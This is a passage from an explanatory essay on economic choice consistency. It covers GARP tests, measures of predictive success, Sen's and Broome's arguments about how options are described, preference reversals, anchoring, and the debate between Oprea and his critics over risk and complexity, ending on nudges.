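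The average consistency scores were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket. But individuals' scores in the two settings were essentially uncorrelated, so someone who chose consistently in the experiment was no more likely than anyone else to shop consistently. Three other measures of consistency gave the same result.

Noise may explain part of this result, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Among customers with four years of records, supermarket scores from one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from the other pair, and a score that unstable can't predict anything else well. Suppose the supermarket score correlates at 0.15 with itself on a second measurement, and the experimental score at 0.5, which is a guess. If both measured a single trait perfectly apart from noise, they would correlate at about √(0.15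 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27. With over a thousand people, Chen and colleagues could hardly have missed a correlation of that size, though they could easily have missed a weaker one between two partly separate abilities.

The supermarket score also has problems. The "price" of meat for each customer is the average she paid per kilogram, so it goes up if she switches from pork to a more expensive meat. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at pork and leafy vegetables, which makes this less of a worry. Customers' tastes also seemed to vary with the season, shifting towards vegetables in spring. Someone whose tastes change may violate GARP over a year without making any mistake. The index was clearly higher than it would have been if spending had been shuffled at random between the budgets for 77 per cent of people in the experiment, but for only 23 per cent in the supermarket.

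People's scores were more similar across tasks when the tasks were more similar. In a second experiment, 302 other customers divided money between two accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. Their scores on the three tasks correlated at 0.25 to 0.41. Part of this correlation may come from people using the same shortcut in different tasks, since those who picked options near the middle in the first task were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the second. Practice also seems to matter, since people who shopped more often had higher scores in the supermarket, but not in the experiment.

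There may still be such a thing as a consistent person, but no single score seems to identify one. In the experiment in China, neither income nor education clearly predicted the index, which makes the Dutch link with wealth harder to interpret.

### Consistent generosity

A person can be both generous and consistent. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, asked whether gifts to strangers fit a utility function as purchases do. They gave 176 economics students a series of problems in which each student divided tokens with an anonymous fellow student. A token's value in points depended on who got it, and each point was worth ten cents. In one problem, a student had 60 tokens, each worth one point if she kept it and two if she gave it away. In another she had 75, each worth two points if she kept it and one if she gave it away. Changing these values changes the price of generosity,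 so GARP applies to gifts as it does to tea and coffee.

Of the 176 students, 158 had no violations. Another 14 had an index of 1 despite a violation, which means a tiny change to their choices would have removed it. Only three scored below 0.95. Over 40 per cent of the students fitted one of three simple rules exactly. The table gives the points each rule would produce in the two problems, with the student's own points first.

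| Rule | 60 tokens, giving is cheap | 75 tokens, giving is dear | Students who fitted it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get as much as possible for oneself | 60 and 0 | 150 and 0 | 22.7% |
| Give both people the same | 40 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 14.2% |
| Make the total as large as possible | 0 and 120 | 150 and 0 | 6.2% |

All three rules satisfy GARP. The selfish students maximised their own points, the equalisers maximised the smaller of the two people's points, and the third group maximised the sum. A student who gives away all 60 tokens in one problem and keeps all 75 in the other is following a single ranking throughout, even though her choices may look erratic.

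Spiteful choices can be consistent too. Andreoni and Miller gave 34 of the students more problems, in which they chose only how much every point was worth for both people, from nothing to ten cents. In one problem, choosing ten cents gave the student $1 and the other person $13, while choosing six cents gave the student 60 cents and the other person $7.80. Eight of the 34 gave up some of their own money at least once, mostly when the other person would have received far more than they did. A single ranking could account for the choices of four of those eight.

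So people who satisfy GARP may be selfish, fair-minded or envious, and we have to look at what they gave to tell which.

### How much the test rules out

Passing a test is impressive only if it was possible to fail. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, point out that when purchases satisfy GARP, this may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that almost anything would have passed. To distinguish the two, they use a measure from the economist Reinhard Selten. The area of a theory is the share of all possible behaviour that it allows. Selten, in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, defines predictive success as

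m = r − a,

where r is the share of people whose behaviour fits the theory and a is the area. A theory that allows everything has r = 1 and a = 1, so its success is zero, however many people it fits.

We can work out the area for the tea buyer. She could have afforded her second basket in the first week only if she spent at least two thirds of her second week's money on tea, which was expensive that week but cheap the week before. If she split her money at random each week, with every split equally likely, the chance of that would be one in three. To contradict herself, she would also have to spend at least two thirds of her first week's money on coffee, which again has a one in three chance. A random buyer would therefore contradict herself only one time in nine, so the area is 8/9, or about 0.89. We would have learned very little from finding no contradiction in these two weeks.

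More budgets make the test harder to pass. Andreoni and Miller simulated students who divided their tokens at random, and 78.1 per cent of them violated GARP on the eight problems that most real students faced, so the area was about 0.22. Of the 142 students who faced those problems, 129 had no violations, so the predictive success was 0.91 − 0.22 = 0.69. The other 34 students faced eleven problems, and the area fell to 0.05. Slightly fewer of them passed (29 of 34, or 85 per cent), but the predictive success rose to 0.80.

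In the Dutch experiment, every simulated random chooser violated GARP, so the area was close to zero. But only 22.8 per cent of the real participants passed, so the predictive success was 0.23. Dembo and colleagues analysed an even more demanding experiment with three accounts, in which only 20 of 154 people passed exactly. These results make exact maximisation look poor, though it is a harsh standard for people making dozens of choices with a mouse. If we count a score above 0.925 as a pass, more than half of the Dutch participants pass, compared with about 5 per cent of random choosers, so the predictive success of this looser theory is at least about 0.45.

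### Why more goods make the test easier

Real shoppers choose among far more than two goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that the consistency test usually becomes easier to pass as the number of goods grows, even though shoppers have more to keep track of. In their opening example, which has two budgets, the area is 40/49, or about 0.82, with two goods and about 0.95 with three.

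If the tea buyer had split her second week's money evenly, she would not have violated GARP. She would have bought 2.5 packets of tea and 5 of coffee, which she could not have afforded at the first week's prices because they would have cost £12.50. Her choices contradict each other only if, in both weeks, she spends at least two thirds of her money on the goods that are cheaper in the other week. Now suppose the shop sells 20 goods, ten priced like tea and ten like coffee. Someone who divides her money among them at random will rarely spend that much on one group, just as 20 tosses of a coin are less likely than two to come up at least two thirds heads. The chance of doing so in a given week falls from one in three to about 6.5 per cent. The chance of a contradiction is the square of that, or about one in 240, so the area is over 0.995.

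Crawford and Tian's theorem covers any fixed number of purchases and cycles of any length. If K is the number of goods, then

area ≥ 1 − C × e^(−cK),

where C is the number of possible cycles among the purchases and c is a positive number that depends on how prices vary. As K grows, the last term shrinks exponentially and the area approaches 1. The theorem assumes that relative prices stay within fixed limits and that they go on varying as goods are added. It doesn't guarantee that every extra good raises the area, only that the area ends up close to 1.

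To see how soon this happens in practice, Crawford and Tian simulated budgets in which prices varied much as they did in the grocery records of 2,100 households around Denver. With ten observations, the area passes 0.9 at nine goods and 0.95 at eleven. With 20 observations, it passes the same levels at just 13 and 15 goods. Even with 50 observations, it reaches 0.95 by 20 goods. A household that buys 20 kinds of food could therefore spend at random for almost a year and still be very likely to look like a perfect maximiser.

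### Making the test harder to pass

Researchers can make the test more demanding by assuming more about people's preferences. A common assumption is that goods are separable, meaning that they fall into groups and a person's ranking within one group doesn't depend on what she buys from the others. Her choice between tea and coffee, for instance, must not depend on whether she is having cake. With 24 goods and ten observations, Crawford and Tian find an area of 0.9996 without this assumption. The area falls to at most 0.73 if the goods form three separable groups of eight, and to at most 0.07 if they form six groups of four. A stronger version, in which total utility is the sum of the groups' utilities, lowers these figures to 0.66 and 0.005.

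This assumption makes a failure harder to interpret. A woman who buys white wine with fish and red wine with beef may fail the test because her taste in wine depends on her dinner, even though a single ranking of whole meals would explain everything she buys. Chen and colleagues relied on a similar assumption when they studied meat and vegetables without looking at the rest of the shopping. Random spending would usually fail their test badly, but some of the inconsistency they found may come from what else the customers were buying.

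Collecting more observations also helps a little, as long as the person's tastes stay the same. That assumption is more plausible for 25 choices made in one sitting than for two years of grocery purchases.

In an experiment, researchers can instead choose budgets that cross often. Crawford and Tian extended the design of the Dutch experiment to 20 goods and found an area of 0.60 with 25 choices, compared with 0.99 for budgets based on the grocery prices. But a design meant to make the test more demanding can make it less so. Setting each new budget so that the person can just afford her previous choice raised the area from 0.77 to 0.97 in the simulations with ten goods, because extreme prices pushed some budgets so far in or out that they seldom crossed.

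If the budgets are well chosen, the experiment requires no extra assumption about the person's tastes. But to draw conclusions about her ordinary life, we have to assume that she chooses in much the same way there, and the supermarket study gives us little reason to think so.

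## How the description of the options settles what is coherent

To test whether someone's choices are coherent, we have to decide when she faced the same option twice. A researcher who applies GARP to the tea buyer, for example, assumes that a packet of coffee was the same good to her in both weeks. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

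His best-known example is a polite dinner guest. When the fruit basket holds one apple, she leaves it. When it holds two, she takes one. If we describe her options as "this apple", "that apple" and "nothing", she picks "this apple" when all three are available, but "nothing" when "that apple" is gone.

Her choices break a rule that economists call the contraction condition. If someone chooses an option from a set, she should also choose it from any smaller set that includes it. Anyone who always picks the top option in a single strict ranking follows this rule, because an option that ranks above two others also ranks above either of them alone. Breaking it usually looks foolish. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives the example of a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies after hearing there is also chocolate mousse.

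The guest's choices are sensible, and they are consistent if we describe the options as she probably sees them. Both follow from a single ranking in which taking an apple and leaving one for somebody else comes first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

An extra option can also change what the chooser knows. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this by separating what he chooses from what he may get. He likes tea in a house without cocaine best, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine. When he is offered only tea, he doesn't know which kind of house it is, and he is willing to take the chance. When he is offered cocaine as well,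 he learns which kind it is and stays at home, although his ranking is the same.

To account for the apple, Bossert and Suzumura add a norm to the theory, which lists what a person may not choose on each occasion. Her choices are consistent if she always picks something that ranks at least as high as everything else the norm allows. The guest passes this test because the norm rules out taking the last apple. But Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limits on what a norm can be. We could always write one that rules out everything a person didn't choose, and then any choices would pass.

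### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome showed how general this problem is with the example of Maurice, whose reasons Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out:

- Offered Rome or mountaineering, Maurice chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him.
- Offered home or Rome, he chooses home, because visiting cities bores him.
- Offered mountaineering or home, he chooses mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home.

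He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, since that makes him look cultured. His preferences form a cycle, like the stamp collector's, but his reasons make sense. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two options, which gives the ranking

home when offered Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home when offered mountaineering.

But we can do this for anyone. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who wants only a higher return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when offered Renault" and "Fiat when offered Volkswagen", his cycle disappears too.

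More generally, we can label every option with the date and everything else that was on offer. Then no option appears twice, so no two choices can conflict. The tea buyer satisfies GARP, because coffee in the first week and coffee in the second are different goods. The emptiness problem is that if any difference is enough to make two options distinct, no pattern of choice is incoherent, and the claim that people choose consistently is as empty as Macaulay's truism. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) traces the worry to 1968, when Howard Raiffa complained about a similar move that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

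### Broome's remedy

Broome used Maurice to attack a view of rationality that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he says a Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as cycles. Filipović treats standard decision theory as a formal version of the moderate view. But if any difference is enough to split one option into two, the moderate Humean can't object to any combination of preferences either.

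Broome's remedy is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can count any two outcomes that differ at all as different, but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational. If it really is cowardly to stay at home after turning down the mountains, Maurice may treat the two ways of staying at home as different. If it isn't, he ought to be indifferent between them, and he is inconsistent after all because he ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom.

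Broome's rule solves the emptiness problem, but it requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, which the theory was supposed to do without. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness refused red cells in August 2026 and accepted them in October, after the Governing Body had left the matter to each member's conscience. Under the rule, whether she faced the same option twice depends on whether it is rational to care about the Governing Body's decision. A Witness and an atheist could therefore agree about everything she did and why, but disagree about whether she was consistent.

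Even without religion, the rule can be hard to apply. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so if he had just turned down a chance to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly justifies splitting "home" into two options, we need to know whether it is rational for Maurice to care about feeling silly, and Broome's rule doesn't settle that.

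Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks Broome's rule misplaces the fault. His objection applies to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If we treat agony on a Tuesday and agony on a Wednesday as the same outcome, we have to say that he acts against his own ranking when he picks the Tuesday. But given what he wants, he should pick the Tuesday. His preference is irrational, and we can say so without calling him inconsistent.

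Schwarz would therefore let an outcome include everything the person ultimately cares about. He accepts that any behaviour will then fit the theory, since we can always imagine someone whose only goal is to behave that way. He thinks the dispute with economists is largely verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they assign utilities to material goods, whereas philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals. This seems mostly right, but it means that nobody can use the philosophers' theory to show from a person's choices alone that she is inconsistent.

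### What redescription fails to explain

Baccelli and Mongin have three complaints about redescription: it is trivial, often incomplete, and cut off from the rest of decision theory. They illustrate the last two with a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 numbered balls and wins a prize in millions of francs. She first chooses between A and B, then between C and D:

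| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C. But A and B pay the same on balls 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those balls, the two choices are identical, so someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must also prefer C to D.

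Defenders of expected utility reply that ball 11 brings different outcomes in B and D. With B she gets nothing *and regrets it*, because she gave up a certain 100 million. With D she would probably have won nothing anyway, so she feels little regret.

Baccelli and Mongin answer that this counts only some of the regrets. Someone who chooses A and draws ball 5 may regret missing 500 million. If we compare what each ball pays under the two options, the possible regrets are the same in both choices, so they give her no reason to switch. A theory of disappointment can explain Allais's choices, because B pays 139 million on average and D pays 50 million, so winning nothing is a bigger let-down with B. But it explains them by breaking the principle that the redescription was meant to save.

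The complaint about triviality applies even to the apple example. Once we relabel the options, the guest no longer faces the same apple twice, so she can't break the contraction condition. But then the condition doesn't predict her choices. Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription from which the puzzling choice follows.

They probably take this complaint too far. In another version of Sen's example, a guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but when only the two smaller slices are on offer, she takes the smaller. We can redescribe her options by rank, as "largest", "second-largest" and "smallest". Baccelli and Mongin say that the contraction condition then has nothing to apply to. But with these labels, the plate of two holds the largest and second-largest slices, and the plate of three holds both of those and the smallest, so the condition does apply. Since she chose the second-largest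 slice from three, she should choose it from two, and she does. We can also predict that she will take the second-largest of five. Her choice could prove us wrong because the same labels apply to the new plate, which would not be possible if we made up a new label for every plate.

### Whose description?

Mamou (2018) argues in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that the emptiness problem isn't a problem for decision theory, because the theory takes as given a description of the options that includes everything the person cares about. Textbook examples about bets on the colour of a ball, for instance, assume that you care about the money and not the colour. Maurice can describe his holidays by destination alone or include cowardice as well, but the two descriptions can't both capture exactly what matters to him. His preferences are inconsistent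 if only the destination matters, but not if cowardice matters too.

Filipović objects that Herb can say he cares which other shares are offered alongside Fiat. But Herb is assumed to want only a higher return, and Fiat's return doesn't depend on the alternatives. So he is choosing bad means to his own end, and Broome's moderate Humean can criticise that without judging the end. If Herb would give up money to avoid buying Fiat over Volkswagen, he has a second aim, and his choices are odd but not inconsistent.

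The philosopher James Dreier suggested finding out what people care about by asking them about choices they could never face. For example, we could ask Maurice whether he would rather go mountaineering or stay at home as he would if Rome were the only alternative, so that staying at home would not be cowardly. His explanation implies that he would rather stay at home. If he says he would go mountaineering, or admits that he had never noticed the cycle in his preferences, we have good reason to doubt the explanation.

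We also have to split the right option. Mamou imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle but loves skiing and would choose the mountains over home in any case. She feels homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so for her we should split "Rome".

Baccelli and Mongin also think we should distinguish outcomes only where the person prefers one to the other, if we need a rule. But they doubt that asking people will always work. Most people could tell us whether they were being polite, but few could say whether winning nothing on ball 11 is a different outcome in B and D.

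Filipović would rather keep the simple descriptions and accept that cycles are sometimes rational. He points out that a dealer could still exploit Maurice, like the stamp collector, after we have split "home". Maurice pays to swap the mountains for Rome, and then Rome for home. The dealer then offers him the mountains again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays to go back. Broome thought this was like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, since the offer itself makes his position worse. Both can excuse Maurice, Broome by including the cowardice in the description of the option and Filipović by making an exception to the rule against cycles.

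### Before calling someone inconsistent

So the context of a choice has to include what else the person could have had and what she believed about those options. An apple is the last one only if there are no others, and a visitor who is offered cocaine learns something about the house.

We also need to know how the options were presented to her. A diner who always orders the first dish on the menu will choose soup one day and fish the next if the menu lists the same two dishes in a different order. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* (2018) proves that a way of choosing fits a single strict ranking exactly when it ignores how the options are presented and satisfies a version of the contraction condition. We could call the diner consistent if she wanted whatever is listed first, but very few diners do.

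We still have to find out which differences matter to her. As with the Au and their supposed dislike of debt, we need evidence other than the choices in dispute, since the guest may have left the apple just because she wasn't hungry. We could ask her, or see whether she also leaves the last pear and whether she eats the last apple when she is at home alone. If she takes the last pear in front of everyone and says she never thinks about such things, we should go back to describing her options as apples, and her two choices conflict unless her appetite had changed.

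## Inconsistent choices: preference, confusion or mistake

The polite dinner guest's choices fit a single ranking once we know that she cares about not taking the last apple. It is harder to explain why many people rank the same two bets one way when they choose between them and the other way when they price them. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this pattern, which they called a preference reversal.

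### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used these two bets in 1979:

- **Safer bet.** A 35 in 36 chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
- **Riskier bet.** An 11 in 36 chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $1.50.

Participants were shown several pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a riskier one that had nearly the same average payoff ($3.86 and $3.85 in one pair). They chose one bet from each pair, and also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Many chose the safer bet but asked more for the riskier one.

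Suppose a woman chooses the safer bet, but asks $3.50 to sell it and $5 to sell the riskier one. Her choice and her prices then rank the bets in opposite orders. If she would also pay $5 to buy the riskier bet, a dealer can exploit her, as with the stamp collector. She starts with the riskier bet, swaps it for the safer one, sells that for $3.50, and buys the riskier one back for $5, which leaves her with the same bet and $1.50 less. When Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded with participants in this way in 1990, most reversals stopped after a few rounds.

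We could remove the contradiction by treating "the bet when I choose it" and "the bet when I price it" as different options, but hardly anyone would say she cares about the difference.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The bets were imaginary, and Grether and Plott suspected that real money would make people more careful. They paid some participants a flat fee and let others play for money. Participants who chose the safer bet then priced the riskier one higher 56 per cent of the time on the flat fee and 70 per cent of the time when playing for money. Those who chose the riskier bet priced the safer one higher only 11 and 13 per cent of the time, respectively. Real money clearly didn't eliminate the inconsistency, though one experiment is not much evidence that money makes people less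 consistent.

According to an explanation from 1990, reported in *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov, 2015), people give more weight to the size of the prize when they name a price for a bet than when they choose between bets. Someone pricing the riskier bet may start from its $16 prize and not lower the price enough.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, suggest instead that people have stable preferences but find some comparisons hard. The safer bet is nearly the same as $4, so it is easy to price. To price the riskier bet, people have to weigh a large prize against a low chance of winning it. When they are unsure, they tend to name a figure near the middle of the prices on offer, which is too high for the riskier bet. The same difficulty makes direct choices between the bets noisier, but doesn't bias them towards either one.

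If this is right, the reversals should disappear when people value bets on a different scale. Shubatt and Yang asked participants what chance of winning a fixed prize would be as good as each bet, and the overall tendency to reverse disappeared. They found the same with delayed payments, which people valued first in money and then in waiting time. The explanation from 1990 could also account for this, since it attributes the reversals to the use of money as the scale.

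O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, question whether the usual evidence shows unstable preferences at all. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safer bet, but people slip 10 per cent of the time when they choose and 45 per cent of the time when they price, because pricing is harder. If the slips are independent, 0.9 × 0.45 ≈ 41 per cent of people will choose the safer bet and price the riskier one higher. Only 0.1 × 0.55 ≈ 6 per cent will do the opposite. This is the familiar lopsided pattern, and it comes from a single ranking that everybody shares. (To get a majority for one bet in the choices and for the other in the prices, we would also have to suppose that people's tastes differ.)

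O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments and asked which results could have come from stable preferences and noise. Even under their strictest assumptions about the noise, they could statistically rule out that explanation in only about 20 per cent of the experiments, but this test is weak. They then used newer data on the choices and valuations of the same people, and assumed that both tastes and noise follow a bell curve. This time they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80 per cent of 84 sets of results. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the sets and when giving valuations in the other half. So people's answers probably do depend on the question, but not in the single direction that textbooks describe. The rejections could also mean that the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

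### Prices that start from a random number

People whose preferences reverse may still know roughly what things are worth to them. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec challenged this idea in 2003. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball, wine and a box of chocolates. Each student wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew they might really have to buy something.

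The digits are effectively random, but students with high ones offered far more. The fifth with the highest numbers offered $56 for the keyboard on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. In another experiment, the researchers asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer.

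Ariely and his colleagues called this "coherent arbitrariness". Each student's answers could fit a single ranking of products and sums of money, but the ranking would have been different if the student had had a different social security number. If so, a person could satisfy GARP throughout an experiment even if she arrived with no settled idea of what the goods were worth.

Later research supports a weaker version of this. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that random numbers had little effect on the prices people put on ordinary goods. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the noise and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Konstantinos Ioannidis and colleagues (2020) asked a large group whether they would sell a bottle of wine for an obviously random price, and that price did not affect how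 much they later wanted for the bottle. A meta-analysis of 53 studies by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) still found a moderate effect on average. In some of the studies, participants might reasonably have taken the number as a hint about the value of the goods, so adjusting to it would not have been arbitrary. People probably have a rough idea of what a keyboard is worth to them, but it seems vague enough for a number to change it.

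### Lotteries without the risk

Economists and psychologists are arguing about whether a much larger set of odd choices reflects people's tastes or their errors. These are the choices behind prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People will typically pay more than $2.50 for a 10 per cent chance of $25, but less than $22.50 for a 90 per cent chance of it. They will also pay more than the expected loss to avoid an unlikely loss, but less than the expected loss to avoid a likely one. They tend to turn down an even chance of winning or losing $10, accepting such a bet only if the possible win is well above the possible loss. Prospect theory describes people as giving too much weight to small probabilities, too little to large ones, and more weight to losses than to gains.

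Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns have anything to do with risk. He showed participants 100 boxes. In one example, 10 held $25 each and the rest were empty. In the lottery version, participants would get the contents of one box picked at random. In the version he called a "mirror", they would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain. Anyone who values that mirror at more or less than $2.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

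People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. By Oprea's estimate, the pattern for gains and losses was 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was 80 per cent as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly with the lotteries also tended to do so with the mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 per cent of participants showed the pattern with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of valuing anything people have to put together from many parts, and that it is weak evidence about their tastes for risk.

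Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu replied in 2025 that Oprea's participants were confused. Simonsohn summarised their case on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Participants had answered four questions about how a lottery works and four about how a mirror works, and 75 per cent got at least one wrong at the first attempt. Among those who got them all right, the median valuation of a mirror equalled its payout, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory. About 21 per cent of Oprea's participants valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of $25, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

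Simonsohn adds that careless answers alone can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks a price at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50. Carelessness would also explain the correlation, since a person who answers carelessly about lotteries will probably do the same with mirrors.

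In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answers that his critics get their result by looking only at the median. Suppose ten people value a mirror worth $2.50, and six say $2.50 while four say $10. The median is correct, but the mean is $5.50, and all the errors are in the same direction. Among participants who answered every question correctly, the mean valuation of each mirror still departed from its true value in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained. Oprea also points out that the questions were meant to teach the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on, and they made fewer errors as they went.

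When the right answer is close to one end of the scale, even random errors pull the mean towards the middle, so we can't tell from the means whether people used a systematic shortcut or clicked at random. Oprea's *Reply to Data Colada* largely accepts this. He designed the mirrors to measure any behaviour that distorts valuations, including fairly random answers, and he thinks the same behaviour distorts valuations of lotteries. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how much of this behaviour there was in earlier, simpler experiments. Simonsohn's comparison with those experiments suggests there was a good deal less than in Oprea's.

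Peter Wakker, an economist who has written a textbook on prospect theory, raises a separate objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025). He accepts that people make these errors with riskless payments, but says that this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never claimed that the pattern was rational, and wrote that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They based it on general facts about perception, such as the way people judge brightness and temperature by comparison with what they are used to, so we should expect to find it outside gambling.

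Part of this disagreement is about the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that reflects what is good for a person, while Wakker, like many economists, uses it for whatever ranking the person's choices reveal. The claim that people's valuations don't express their preferences is substantial in Oprea's sense but false in Wakker's, because even a mistaken choice reveals a preference. Oprea says he has not refuted prospect theory as a description of what people do, and Wakker seems to agree.

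### Three tests for a mistake

Researchers need a way to judge whether a choice was a mistake that doesn't rely on what they would have chosen themselves. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compare three such tests in *When Are Decisions Improvable*. They call a choice "improvable" if someone with the same information, who knew the person's exact aims and could work out the best option perfectly, would have chosen something else. They avoid the word "mistake" because a quick rule of thumb can be sensible for a busy person even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

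Their main experiment had 999 participants. In a typical problem, a participant chose between $23 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. In another version the certain amount was $25. Someone who cared only about the average would take the certain amount in half of the problems. Participants actually took it about three quarters of the time, giving up a little money on average to avoid a small risk. Bernheim and colleagues applied each test to this caution:

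| Test | What they found | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Did people understand the options? | 75% played safe when they described both options correctly, 67% when they didn't | Caution is not due to misunderstanding |
| Were people confident in their choice? | 78% played safe when fairly confident, 43% when not | Taking the risk is the mistake |
| Do people do the same when there is no risk? | 76% played safe with real risk, 64% took the matching option without any | Caution is the mistake |

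The three tests can't all be right about caution. Bernheim and colleagues checked each of them further, and found problems with all three.

Checking whether people understand their options is a fairly reliable way to identify mistaken choices, but it misses many of them. In riskless problems, where one option was worth more than the other, people chose correctly 97 per cent of the time if they had described the options correctly and 65 per cent of the time if they had not. But people who had described the options correctly still made about a quarter of the wrong choices.

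Low confidence in a risky choice often reflects worry about the outcome. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people why they were less than fully confident about such a choice, the top reason in half of the cases was that the option they had picked might not pay out. A person can expect to feel bad about losing a bet and still be sure it was the right bet to take. Participants attributed their doubts to a possible fault in their own thinking in only 22 per cent of cases.

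The third test, Oprea's, works only if people see that the riskless problems involve no risk. In the main experiment, participants who described a riskless problem as risky took the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time, while everyone else took it 53 per cent of the time. Bernheim and colleagues then ran another experiment with 1,200 people. As in Oprea's, the risky and riskless problems looked the same, but this one used bags of tickets instead of boxes. People took the "safe" option in 60 per cent of the riskless problems without a reminder that there was no risk and in 53 per cent with one, just above the correct 50 per cent. The reminder barely changed how cautious they were when the risk was real.

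This is good evidence for Banki and colleagues' view that many people mistook the mirrors for lotteries. It doesn't quite settle the matter, because Bernheim and colleagues asked people to choose between two options, whereas Oprea asked them to name values. Research on preference reversals suggests that naming values causes errors of its own. Evidence from other simple choices conflicts. Wu found that people treated mirrors and lotteries very differently, while Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated them almost the same. In March 2026, Bernheim and colleagues were still citing both Banki and colleagues' comment and Oprea's reply as working papers.

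If confusion explains everything that people did with the mirrors, their choices there don't show that caution about a few dollars is an error, though it may still be one.

### Better off as judged by whom?

These tests matter because governments and employers use findings about mistakes to justify steering people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call a change in how options are presented a "nudge" if it alters what people tend to do without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. In *Nudge* (2008), they say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In their best-known example, a cafeteria manager notices that customers take more of whatever comes first. Since some food has to come first, she may as well choose fruit.

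Under this standard, the manager doesn't impose her own idea of a good lunch, but it is not clear which of a customer's judgements should count. Suppose Joe takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit does. After lunch he is content either way, so by that judgement both arrangements are fine. If the manager goes by what he would say on New Year's Day, when he is planning to lose weight, she will put the fruit first. But using that judgement means deciding that the resolution is Joe's real view and the appetite is a lapse.

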